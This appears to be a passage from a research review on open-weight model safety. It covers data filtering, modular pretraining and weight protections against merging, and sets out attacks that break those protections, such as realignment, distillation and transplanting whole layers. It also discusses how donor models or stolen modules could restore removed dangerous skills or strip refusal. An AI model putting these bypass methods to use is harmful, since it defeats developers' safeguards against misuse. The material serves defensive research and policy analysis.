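| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

Suppression raised the amount of fine-tuning required twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, and its advantage grew with model size. But that is only about 0.01% of the tokens the model read in pretraining. These token counts are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the ability to predict the text of medical papers is easier to recover than the ability to answer medical questions. After longer fine-tuning, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, but it was no better protected than the token-filtered model.

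### Modular pretraining

Filtering also denies the knowledge to legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but that multiplies the cost. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose training one model with detachable parts. Their method, GRAM, adds several small modules to the MLP in each layer, one for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

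h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here E₁ is the core MLP, which is always on, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. If E₂ were the chess module, the developer would release a model without chess by setting m₂ to 0 and deleting E₂ from the file.

The difficulty is getting the model to store its chess knowledge in the chess module, E₂. Both the core and the chess module process chess text during training. Training on this text always updates the chess module but updates the shared weights only some of the time, about half in the main experiments. When the model trains on ordinary text, a random module is sometimes switched on so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

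Choosing how often chess text updates the shared weights means trading clean removal against performance on ordinary text. In small test models, blocking these updates completely removed the restricted subject most cleanly but made the core worse at ordinary text. Allowing all of them improved the core but left much more of the subject behind.

Roland and colleagues score a model by asking how far through its training an ordinary model reached the same level of text prediction. A score of 0.77 means 77% of the way. The table shows results for models trained on children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters as the restricted subjects:

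| Method | Ordinary stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results came close to those of separate filtered models, while fine-tuning reversed nearly all the unlearning. These findings matter more than the high scores for removed topics, which arise because children's stories share most of their language.

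A more realistic experiment restricted virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as the models grew. GRAM produced five versions of a model with the compute needed to train one. It also worked better than filtering when labelling was poor. With no subject label on half the training text, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better). This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

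The evidence on tampering is much more limited than for *Deep Ignorance*. In these realistic tests, the fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-resourced attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They measured text prediction rather than performance on dangerous tasks, and ran the two largest model sizes only once. They also don't know whether turning such a model into an assistant would weaken the separation between core and modules.

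### Could a donor supply what filtering removed?

Removing refusal from a well-filtered model would reveal little dangerous knowledge, because the model has little. An attacker would have to add that knowledge, possibly from a related model that has it. No published experiment appears to have transferred a complex skill into a filtered language model this way. The closest is Proud and Fram's, which transplanted token rows to give a tiny model isolated facts that had been excluded from its training data. What follows is therefore inferred from experiments on other transfers.

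A task vector from an unfiltered donor would probably carry only part of the skill. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes a task vector as still meaningful when added to "compatible base models", but compatibility may require more than matching parameter shapes. *PACT* (2026) reports that some of the knowledge critical to a task stays in the pretrained model rather than in the task vector. For example, an update that teaches a model to annotate chess games may depend on rules the base model had already learned, so a recipient never trained on text about chess would receive the annotating habit without the rules.

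A recipient model trained on filtered data may also lack the internal features that an imported update relies on. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. An update that relied on such finer distinctions might not work in a filtered model.

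Copying whole layers from an unfiltered model into a filtered one would transfer more of the dangerous knowledge, but it raises the problem of mismatched coordinates. O'Brien and colleagues have published filtered and unfiltered models of identical design, which would make a good test. They pretrained the two separately, so weights in the same position may do different jobs. Copying all the weights would avoid the mismatch, but it would only reproduce the unfiltered model.

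The most promising donor would be a version of the filtered base model that someone had fine-tuned on the missing subject. The resulting update would start from the right weights and include whatever the fine-tuning had taught, and other people could reuse it without finding the data themselves. Lin and colleagues' transfers between Llama versions suggest that the update could also work on closely related versions.

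An attacker who has a donor model with the dangerous knowledge could paste its answers into the filtered model's prompt instead of attempting a transplant. A transplant would work better only for skills that are hard to write down, and researchers have had the least success moving those.

### Modules as ready-made donors

Anyone who obtains a withheld GRAM module avoids most of these difficulties, because the module was trained with the released core and its coordinates already match. Roland and colleagues found that switching a module on restores the model's performance on that module's subject to about the level of an ordinary model and leaves the core's performance unchanged. Several modules also work together, even though the model never trained with all of them on.

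They tested this only inside the original model, with modules the developer still held, so it is an inference that a stolen module would work in the published core. If the core is unchanged, adding the module back rebuilds the model they tested. The module is less certain to work if the developer has fine-tuned the core since removing it, and is unlikely to work in a separately pretrained model.

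A thief who can reach a developer's private module may also be able to take the complete model, which would make reassembly unnecessary. However, the thief needs to steal only the module, because anyone can already download the rest. In the 5-billion-parameter model, each module has about 351 million parameters, roughly 7% of the total. A developer could remove this risk by destroying the modules after training, but could then no longer offer the restricted skills to trusted users. Filtering alone creates no module to steal, which is an advantage for developers who never intend to offer those skills.

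## Experiments with weights built to resist merging

Tests of tamper resistance usually leave out merging, but some defences target it directly. They alter a model's weights so that the model works normally on its own but fails when someone merges it with a related model. Their developers mainly wanted to protect intellectual property. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) describes the opponent as a "free-rider" who downloads a company's specialised model, ignores its licence and merges it into their own model. The paper assumes that both models come from the same base model and that the free-rider has limited resources for training.

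### Changing the weights without changing the model

Separately pretrained models are hard to merge because they hold similar features in different coordinates. The simplest defences create this mismatch on purpose.

Each attention head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. If x and y are the lists of numbers for two tokens, the head decides how much attention x should pay to y from the score

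x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ affects the result. A developer can therefore pick any invertible matrix M, replace W_Q with W_Q M, and replace W_K with W_K M⁻ᵀ, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. The two changes cancel:

(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The model's output stays the same, but its weights may be far from those of related models. The same method works on the value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on.

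For example, if a head has two features and both matrices are the identity, M = diag(10, 0.1) multiplies the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.1.

| | W_Q | W_K | W_Q W_Kᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) |
| Protected | diag(10, 0.1) | diag(0.1, 10) | diag(1, 1) |
| Average of the two | diag(5.5, 0.55) | diag(0.55, 5.5) | diag(3.025, 3.025) |

The original and protected heads do the same thing, yet their average produces scores about three times too large. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so a token that scores 1 higher than another in the original head gets about 2.7 times as much attention there and about 21 times as much in the averaged head. Other choices of M do different damage. If M only flipped every sign, the averaged matrices would be zero and the head could no longer distinguish between tokens.

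Position encodings limit the choice of M. Many language models, including Llama and Qwen, represent word order by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position. This rotation comes between M and M⁻¹, so they cancel only if applying M before the rotation gives the same result as applying it afterwards. The rotation acts on pairs of features, at a different speed for each pair, so M can only rotate each pair and scale its two features equally. In a head with 128 features, that leaves 128 adjustable numbers instead of 16,384. If the two features in the example formed such a pair, diag(10, 0.1) would change the model's output. This limit doesn't apply to the value and output matrices, because the rotation is applied only to queries and keys.

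### PaRaMS and MergeLock

Wei and colleagues' method, PaRaMS, uses only diagonal matrices for M. It also reorders the units inside each MLP, choosing the order that moves the weights furthest from the base model's. This reordering also leaves the output unchanged. Wei and colleagues tested the method on CLIP image models fine-tuned for seven tasks. Merging a protected model with an unprotected one cut accuracy by at least 65 percentage points on both models' tasks. Merged versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced little more than noise.

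In a Llama 2 model that classified emotions in text, protection lowered accuracy after merging from 97.6% to 21.4%. It worked less well on adapters, where only the scaling could be applied, and accuracy fell from 96.1% to 52.7%. Llama 2 rotates its queries and keys, so giving each feature its own random scale, as PaRaMS does, would alter the model slightly unless paired features shared a scale. Wei and colleagues report a single accuracy for the protected and unprotected classifiers. A classifier's accuracy can stay the same despite small changes in its output, so this doesn't show that the protection left the model's outputs unchanged.

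Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced MergeLock in *Model Unmerging*. It changes only the attention weights but uses a more complicated M for each head, combining random mixing, reordering and scaling. They tested it on two sizes of CLIP with eight image tasks and on the text model Flan-T5 with eight language tasks. None of these models rotates its queries and keys.

Wang and colleagues report that protection reduced the performance of merged models by over 95% in most cases. The averages in their tables show a drop that large in 25 of 40 comparisons. Most of the exceptions were image tasks with ten categories, where guessing scores about 10%, so accuracy could hardly have fallen further. The merged Flan-T5 models scored zero on almost every task.

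Both groups also tried to undo the protection. Wei and colleagues found that a free-rider who knew how PaRaMS worked could raise a merged model's accuracy from 7.1% to 80.3%, close to the 84.1% of an unprotected merge. Setting a random tenth of the protected model's weights to zero limited the recovery to 64.4%, but lowered the protected model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%.

Wang and colleagues tried to realign models protected by either method. Against PaRaMS, an algorithm that finds the best reordering of units reversed the protection almost completely. Against MergeLock, they used only rotations, the same restriction as in THESEUS, and recovered just 1 to 15 points on the smaller CLIP model. This was a weak test because MergeLock's design includes stretching, which a rotation can't undo.

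### Building the protection in during training

MergeGuard, from Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, alters what the model computes as well as where its weights lie. It first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights, which is meant to spread the skill over many small ones. It then subtracts the task vector τ from selected weights:

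θ_released = θ_tuned − βmτ

Here m is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the rest. The experiments set β to 1, which returns the selected weights to their base-model values. Chen and colleagues argue that the model can tolerate this reset when used on its own, but that in a merge its remaining changes interfere with the other model's changes.

In the main result, MergeGuard cut merged accuracy by up to 90% with less than 1.5% loss in the protected model. But in an image model tested on eight tasks, protection lowered the model's own accuracy by 1.8 points on average, and by 4.1 points on cars and 4.4 on satellite images.

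The benefit also varied with the task and the merging method. Accuracy after merging by adding task vectors fell from 98.9% to 11.4% on handwritten digits, but only from 73.9% to 54.3% on scenes. With another merging method, scene accuracy fell by less than six percentage points. The language models tested included Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma 2. After merging, Gemma 2's scores fell from 69.6% to 1.5% on school mathematics and from 64.0% to 21.3% on programming.

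Chen and colleagues tested two ways of recovering the image skills. The first raised average merged accuracy from 40.3% to 64.6%, and the second raised it to 51.8%. The base model scores 65.1% without fine-tuning, so neither method recovered a useful amount of the specialised skill.

PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeGuard are designed for complete models, but many developers share only adapters. TRAP², which Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, covers both. It exploits the fact that merging usually changes an update's strength. Averaging four updates, for instance, applies each at a quarter of its original strength. TRAP² trains an update to work at full strength and fail at any other, by minimising

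L(1) − c · E[w(s) L(s)]

L(s) is the loss when the update is applied at strength s, and E is the average over strengths clearly above or below 1. The weighting w(s) compensates for the weaker training signal at low strengths, and c sets the balance between the model's usefulness and its protection.

In the main test, Jang and colleagues merged eight image adapters, one of them protected, in 13 ways. With the smaller CLIP model, accuracy was between 23.1% and 41.6%, compared with 48.0% to 55.0% when no adapter was protected. The base model scored 42.5% with no adapters, higher than any of the merges that included the protected one. To get these results, the researchers searched for the best merging strength, including full strength. The protected adapters were as accurate as ordinary ones when used alone.

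TRAP² also worked on complete CLIP models and on an image network without attention layers. Protected adapters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could still solve mathematics word problems when used alone, but lost that ability when merged with an unprotected adapter. The older methods did badly on image adapters. MergeLock ruined the adapters even before merging, and PaRaMS barely affected the merged result.

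Jang and colleagues then gave the person merging the models some relevant data. Fine-tuning the merged model brought it to 45.5%, compared with 56.9% without protection. A method that uses the original models' outputs to learn how to merge them reached 49.2%, compared with 73.8% without protection. Both results with protection are only slightly better than the base model's. The protection makes each training step take 1.7 times as long, and c has to be tuned for each dataset.

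### A later attack on the defences

The methods that rely on cancelling matrices were soon broken. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked several defences using only the protected model and its public base model. The attacker did not need to know which defence the developer had used, or whether the model was protected at all.

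They included MergeBarrier, introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, which tries to remove the path of low loss between a protected model and its relatives. They also proposed their own defence, ARF, which pushes the attention weights away from the base model's during fine-tuning and then applies cancelling matrices. The table shows average scores on the protected model's task after merging. The image results cover eight tasks, and the Qwen2 results cover instruction following, school mathematics and programming.

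| Protection | CLIP, merged | CLIP, merged after attack | Qwen2 7B, merged | Qwen2 7B, merged after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | – | 49.1 | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.5 | 66.4 | 3.1 | 48.9 |
| MergeLock | 5.1 | 66.4 | 2.3 | 49.0 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 47.1 |
| MergeGuard | 34.0 | 50.6 | – | – |
| ARF | 4.6 | 27.4 | – | – |

The attack reversed PaRaMS and MergeLock almost completely, and using both together gave no extra protection. MergeLock was therefore weaker than its resistance to rotations had suggested. MergeGuard kept more of its effect. ARF did best and lowered the protected model's own accuracy by less than one percentage point, but Guo and colleagues designed both ARF and the attack, and TAR also looked strong until other people tested it. The comparison did not include TRAP².

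### How well the protection fits misuse

These defences help an owner who wants to stop others from merging a particular model. They don't stop anyone from running it, so protecting a dangerous specialist model this way hinders only an attacker who needs its skill closely combined with another skill.

It also doesn't stop someone who wants to spread a dangerous skill from publishing unprotected weights, as people already do with models that have had refusal removed. Models released before their owners thought of protecting them remain available too.

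A developer could instead protect the recipient model. Wang and colleagues mention this purpose, warning that an attacker might merge in a harmful model to compromise the original's safety. If merging a safety-trained model with an unsafe one produced obvious nonsense, a careless user would not unknowingly end up with a capable model that had lost its refusal behaviour. This would be useful because merging can weaken safety by accident. But the protection would also block merges that add safety to a specialist model.

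Even without a donor, a determined attacker could still fine-tune a protected recipient or edit out its refusal behaviour directly. The attacker could also make a compatible donor by fine-tuning a copy of the protected model. With PaRaMS or MergeLock, both copies would start in the same altered coordinates, so they should merge about as well as other closely related models.

Mathematically, PaRaMS and MergeLock also can't protect against transplanting complete blocks. Every change they make cancels within a single attention block or MLP, so anyone who copies a complete block from a protected donor copies both halves of each cancelling pair, and the block works in the recipient exactly as the unprotected block would have. They therefore disrupt averaging, adding task vectors and copying isolated matrices, but they can't prevent the layer swapping that combined mathematics with a second language,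 or the transfer of all the MLP weights that carried refusal between models. MergeGuard and TRAP² don't rely on cancellation, so this argument doesn't apply to them, but their main experiments don't test whole-layer transplants.

An attacker can also train a new model on the protected model's outputs and merge that instead. When Wei and colleagues tried this against the stronger version of PaRaMS, the merge reached 82.3% accuracy, nearly as good as an unprotected merge. They consider the approach impractical because it costs more than fine-tuning a model from scratch on the task. That reasoning applies to a free-rider who could obtain labelled data and wants to save money. But for a rare dangerous skill, correct answers may be the hardest thing to obtain, and the attacker would get them from the protected model.

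The main experiments on PaRaMS, MergeLock, MergeGuard, TRAP² and ARF measure image recognition, image generation, text classification, instruction following, mathematics and programming. None tests refusal or a stand-in for a dangerous skill. Most also merge one protected specialist with others from the same base model, which differs from mixing a safety-trained assistant with its own base model.

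These experiments also don't include alignment based on activations, such as THESEUS or BiCo. In the closest test, Jang and colleagues used RegMean, a merging method that uses sample data to work out how to combine each layer's weights. Accuracy was 9.5% with a TRAP²-protected adapter and 49.1% without protection. But RegMean doesn't translate one model's coordinates into another's, so the result provides little evidence about methods that do. PaRaMS and MergeLock might be especially vulnerable to such methods, because both protections preserve the activations entering and leaving each complete block.

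## The case for and against withholding weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the people its safeguards are meant to restrain can try to remove them. A developer can avoid this by keeping the weights private, sharing them with only some people, or publishing them only after certain tests. These choices determine which models can become donors and recipients. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of whether withholding weights reduces misuse, so the debate rests on argument, legal analysis and a few events that people interpret differently.

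### Options between full release and none

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, in which a developer opens a model further only when risk assessment and demonstrated safety justify it. The main options differ in what outsiders receive:

| Option | What outsiders receive | Can the model be a donor or recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | No |
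| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised model on the developer's servers | No, unless customers can download the changed weights |
| Vetted access | The weights, for approved people | Only for those people, unless a copy leaks |
| Staged release | Wider access in steps, possibly ending with the weights | Not until the weights are public |
| Release conditional on tests | The weights, if modified versions pass | Yes, if it passes |
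| Full release | The weights | Yes, permanently |

An interface keeps the weights private but doesn't stop skills from spreading, because customers can train another model on the original model's answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train the model on their own data without receiving the weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines argues that this provides most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. The company has an interest in this view because it offers such a service. It accepts that hosted fine-tuning creates more opportunities for misuse than an interface alone.

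The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.ai widened access, and it published the weights last. Z.ai issued its release statement on 14 August 2026, and by early October people were sharing copies with weakened refusal. The staged release may have given defenders time to prepare, but it eventually supplied the same recipient model as an immediate release would have.

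None of these options removes models already in circulation. Many models that can serve as donors for weakening refusal are already public, so a developer can only limit this kind of transfer by withholding capable recipients. Withholding could do more to limit the transfer of a rare skill if no public model has it, but someone with the right data could still fine-tune a public model to have that skill and use it as the donor.

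### How developers decide what to release

Thinking Machines applied its approach to Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models whose weights it published in 2026. It ran its own safety tests and had four outside organisations test Inkling. The company had concluded that refusal was not a lasting safeguard, so it also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open models. The company therefore judged that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

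Thinking Machines reports these conclusions without the scores behind them, so readers can't tell how close the comparisons were. It also doesn't say what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next, or what should stop it. Neither Inkling model is among the most capable in the world, and the company expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier.

The November 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai sorts models into three zones. If the risk from both the original model and its likely modified versions is broadly acceptable, the model is in the green zone and the developer can publish it. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, it is up to hosting sites, defenders and others to respond.

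The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. A dangerous ability that may be tolerable in a closed model, because the developer can watch for abuse and block users, could be unacceptable in an open model, which anyone can modify and run unsupervised. Developers are also supposed to consider how well society could withstand the harm. But they weigh these factors using "holistic judgment" rather than a formula, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

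### The case for withholding

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so withholding them while the danger is uncertain leaves it free to publish later or not at all. This argument is stronger because technical safeguards are weak, and a developer that discovers a problem after release can't count on them to contain it. The cost of modifying a large model adds little protection, because one team can remove a safeguard or transplant a skill and then share the result.

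The best argument against withholding weights is that a developer controls only its own release. If a competitor publishes a similar model, withholding gives up the benefits of openness and prevents little misuse. The Atlantic Council observes that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese companies. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, gives the example of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Its weights were released on 27 July 2026, and independent measures placed it within one generation of the leading American models. American developers acting alone could therefore do little to reduce the supply of strong open-weight models.

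This reply is weaker for the developer of the strongest open model, because no equivalent is available yet. Withholding could also help by delaying access. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, so that they could prepare their defences. Such a delay reduces harm only if defenders fix the flaws in time.

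### The case for release

Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally and how easily its safeguards fail. Thinking Machines credits open weights with the discovery that editing a single direction in a model's internal activations can stop it from refusing requests. Supporters of withholding can reply that vetted researchers could do the same work under supervision, but a developer that chooses who may examine its model can exclude its critics. Qi and colleagues found the weaknesses in TAR by testing models its developers had published, and Rosati and colleagues challenged the *Deep Ignorance* results in the same way.

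An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) says that open weights let organisations keep control of their data, adapt models to their needs and avoid depending on a single provider. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes a ban, arguing that attackers use advanced AI and defenders need comparably capable models.

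Defenders may not need public weights, because a developer can give them early access to a closed model. But it is hard to decide who qualifies, and a hospital or small software company is less likely to get access than a large security firm. It may also not be allowed to send sensitive data to someone else's servers.

In this debate, sovereignty means a country's ability to run AI without another country's permission. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and 4 combine that approach with training from scratch, so more than half rely at least partly on weights that someone else published.

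Released weights cannot be recalled. This makes release dangerous, but it is also an advantage for governments, because no foreign order can switch off a model they run on their own computers. In June 2026, by contrast, an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two closed models for all its customers.

But open weights don't provide full independence. Sharma argues that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the services around them, which creates a new dependency. CFG, a European think tank, supports open models but says their benefits for sovereignty require parallel investment in safety and in society's preparedness. The sovereignty argument also doesn't require developers to publish every frontier model, because a government may be able to meet many of its needs with a somewhat weaker one.

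### Does a similar model already exist?

Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, which is close to zero if a new model offers a malicious user nothing that public models don't already provide. Thinking Machines relied on this reasoning for Inkling. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai also uses it to decide how much testing a release needs. Models that would surpass the best closed models need the most, and those well below them need much less.

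In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting models with widely available weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. That advice predates open models that can build working cyberattacks, so it can't settle whether restrictions are justified now.

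Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can be misleading because small increases can add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Under the framework, developers should therefore review periodically whether the cumulative trend warrants changing their thresholds.

Transfer also makes a release harder to assess, because the most dangerous result may come from combining the new model with another. Suppose a chess tutor that knows only English is already public, and a company plans to release a model that is fluent in Hungarian but plays chess badly. The new model would appear to add nothing on a chess test, but if the two share a base model, someone might merge them into a good Hungarian chess tutor, much as Akiba and colleagues combined mathematics with Japanese.

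Nobody has shown this kind of transfer with a dangerous skill, and a person could often use two models side by side instead. The example shows only that comparing a new model with the best existing one can miss some of the risk. It can also count against withholding weights, since withholding the Hungarian model would achieve little if a compatible one were already public.

### How US federal review treats open weights

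President Trump signed an executive order on 3 June 2026 calling for a framework to test advanced models before release. Officials presented the framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. People briefed on it told reporters that it excludes open models (Axios, *Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. Taking part is voluntary, and the framework says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

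Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) describes the exemption for open-weight models as covering those made by US companies. The framework can't reach Chinese models in practice anyway, because it relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that "China doesn't care about that."

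Fortune (2026) points out that the exclusion seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese open models that are nearly as capable as the best American ones. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap* (2026) replies that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. That is a good reason to design a different test for open models, but a weak reason not to test them at all. Testing before release matters more for an open model because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

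The exemption may already have changed. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might face review later if their capabilities made a leap. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that by 13 August the White House was preparing to include powerful open models.

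In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government still hadn't published the framework. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covers. The public record therefore shows that there was an exemption in early August and a reported plan to narrow it, but not what happened to that plan.

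### Export controls and a possible ban

American export law has mostly not restricted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* says the Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered certain closed models but excluded any whose weights were public. According to Tech Policy Press, the reason was practical, since nobody can contain the worldwide spread of weights once they are published. It adds that the Commerce Department doesn't currently enforce the rule's licensing requirement.

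The order that led Anthropic to shut down Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 concerned access to closed models. Khawam explains that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

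Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day, and customers who had lost access could switch to it, though it was somewhat weaker. Lawfare presents the release as a market response, but a company can't build such a model overnight, so the timing shows only that Z.ai had an alternative ready. The episode provides no evidence about whether misuse rose or fell.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The clearest one is before publication, when a single company holds the weights. For many of the strongest open models, that company is in China, so the Chinese government is best placed to act.

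The Chinese government has sent mixed signals about openness. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged open source, but Webster notes that the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable. In October, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reported draft Chinese export controls that signalled a possible move away from openness. If China did restrict releases, the argument that someone else will publish anyway would be much weaker, though models that people had already downloaded could still be used as donors and recipients.

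The US government could also act against Chinese models. In July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected it to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them. Listing a company wouldn't remove the copies of its weights that people have already downloaded. Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese open models because it would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. That argument concerns competition, so a government worried mainly about misuse could accept it and still want limits on the most dangerous models.

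It is also unclear what a ban would cover. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) raise this question in *Where the Weight Lies*, and also question whether anyone could enforce a ban. Anthropic says it is against a ban, but Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), a hostile account, argues that the company wants to prohibit everything that makes open-weight models good. The dispute depends largely on what counts as a ban, since a rule can allow publication in principle and still set conditions that few developers can meet.

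### Free speech and liability

Any American licensing system for weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Some US courts have treated computer code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Weights are harder to classify as speech, since nobody writes or reads billions of numbers to express something. A rule aimed at what a model can do, rather than the ideas it conveys, would also face a less demanding test in court.

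Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. This is sensible because courts usually expect a licensing system for speech to have definite standards, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. A system that met these requirements would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if judges decided that weights are speech.

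Regulation faces obstacles besides free speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. American agencies generally need clear authority from Congress before they impose rules of great economic or political importance, so an executive order would be a weak basis for mandatory licensing.

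The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai treats it as an open question who should be responsible for harm when someone alters an open model after release. One possible solution is a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability if they met certain requirements before publishing a model. This could encourage developers to test modified versions of their models, but if the requirements covered only fine-tuning, they would have no legal reason to test other kinds of modification.

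### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Act does not ban the open release of those models, but their developers must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity even if they publish the weights.

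Under the rules, anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk also takes on a provider's duties. As a rough indicator, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Merging or transplanting weights takes a tiny fraction of that, so under this indicator someone could greatly change what a model does without taking on a provider's duties.

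### Transfer in release assessments

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai comes closest to covering transfer between models. It includes merging in its list of changes for worst-case tests, along with fine-tuning, direct editing and pruning. But it describes all of these as ways to break a safeguard, and doesn't discuss using a second model to supply a skill that the first one lacks.

Its rules for repeating tests have a similar gap. A developer should test again after a material change to the model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release, all of which are changes the developer makes. If another company publishes a compatible specialist a year later, none of these conditions applies, although the periodic review of capability trends might catch it.

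Thinking Machines tested fine-tuned versions of Inkling but does not mention merging. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss did not test merging. Rules that apply only to complete models could miss transfers, because a task vector does nothing until someone adds it to a model. If a company withheld a specialist model but published its task vector, anyone with the base model would still have most of what the specialist could provide as a donor.

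A developer could begin to close this gap without testing every possible donor. Transfers have worked best between closely related models, so the developer could merge a new model with its base, its earlier versions and a few popular models built on the same base, then repeat the dangerous-capability tests on the merged models. These tests couldn't cover donors that don't exist yet, so the developer would still have to decide how large a safety margin to leave for them.
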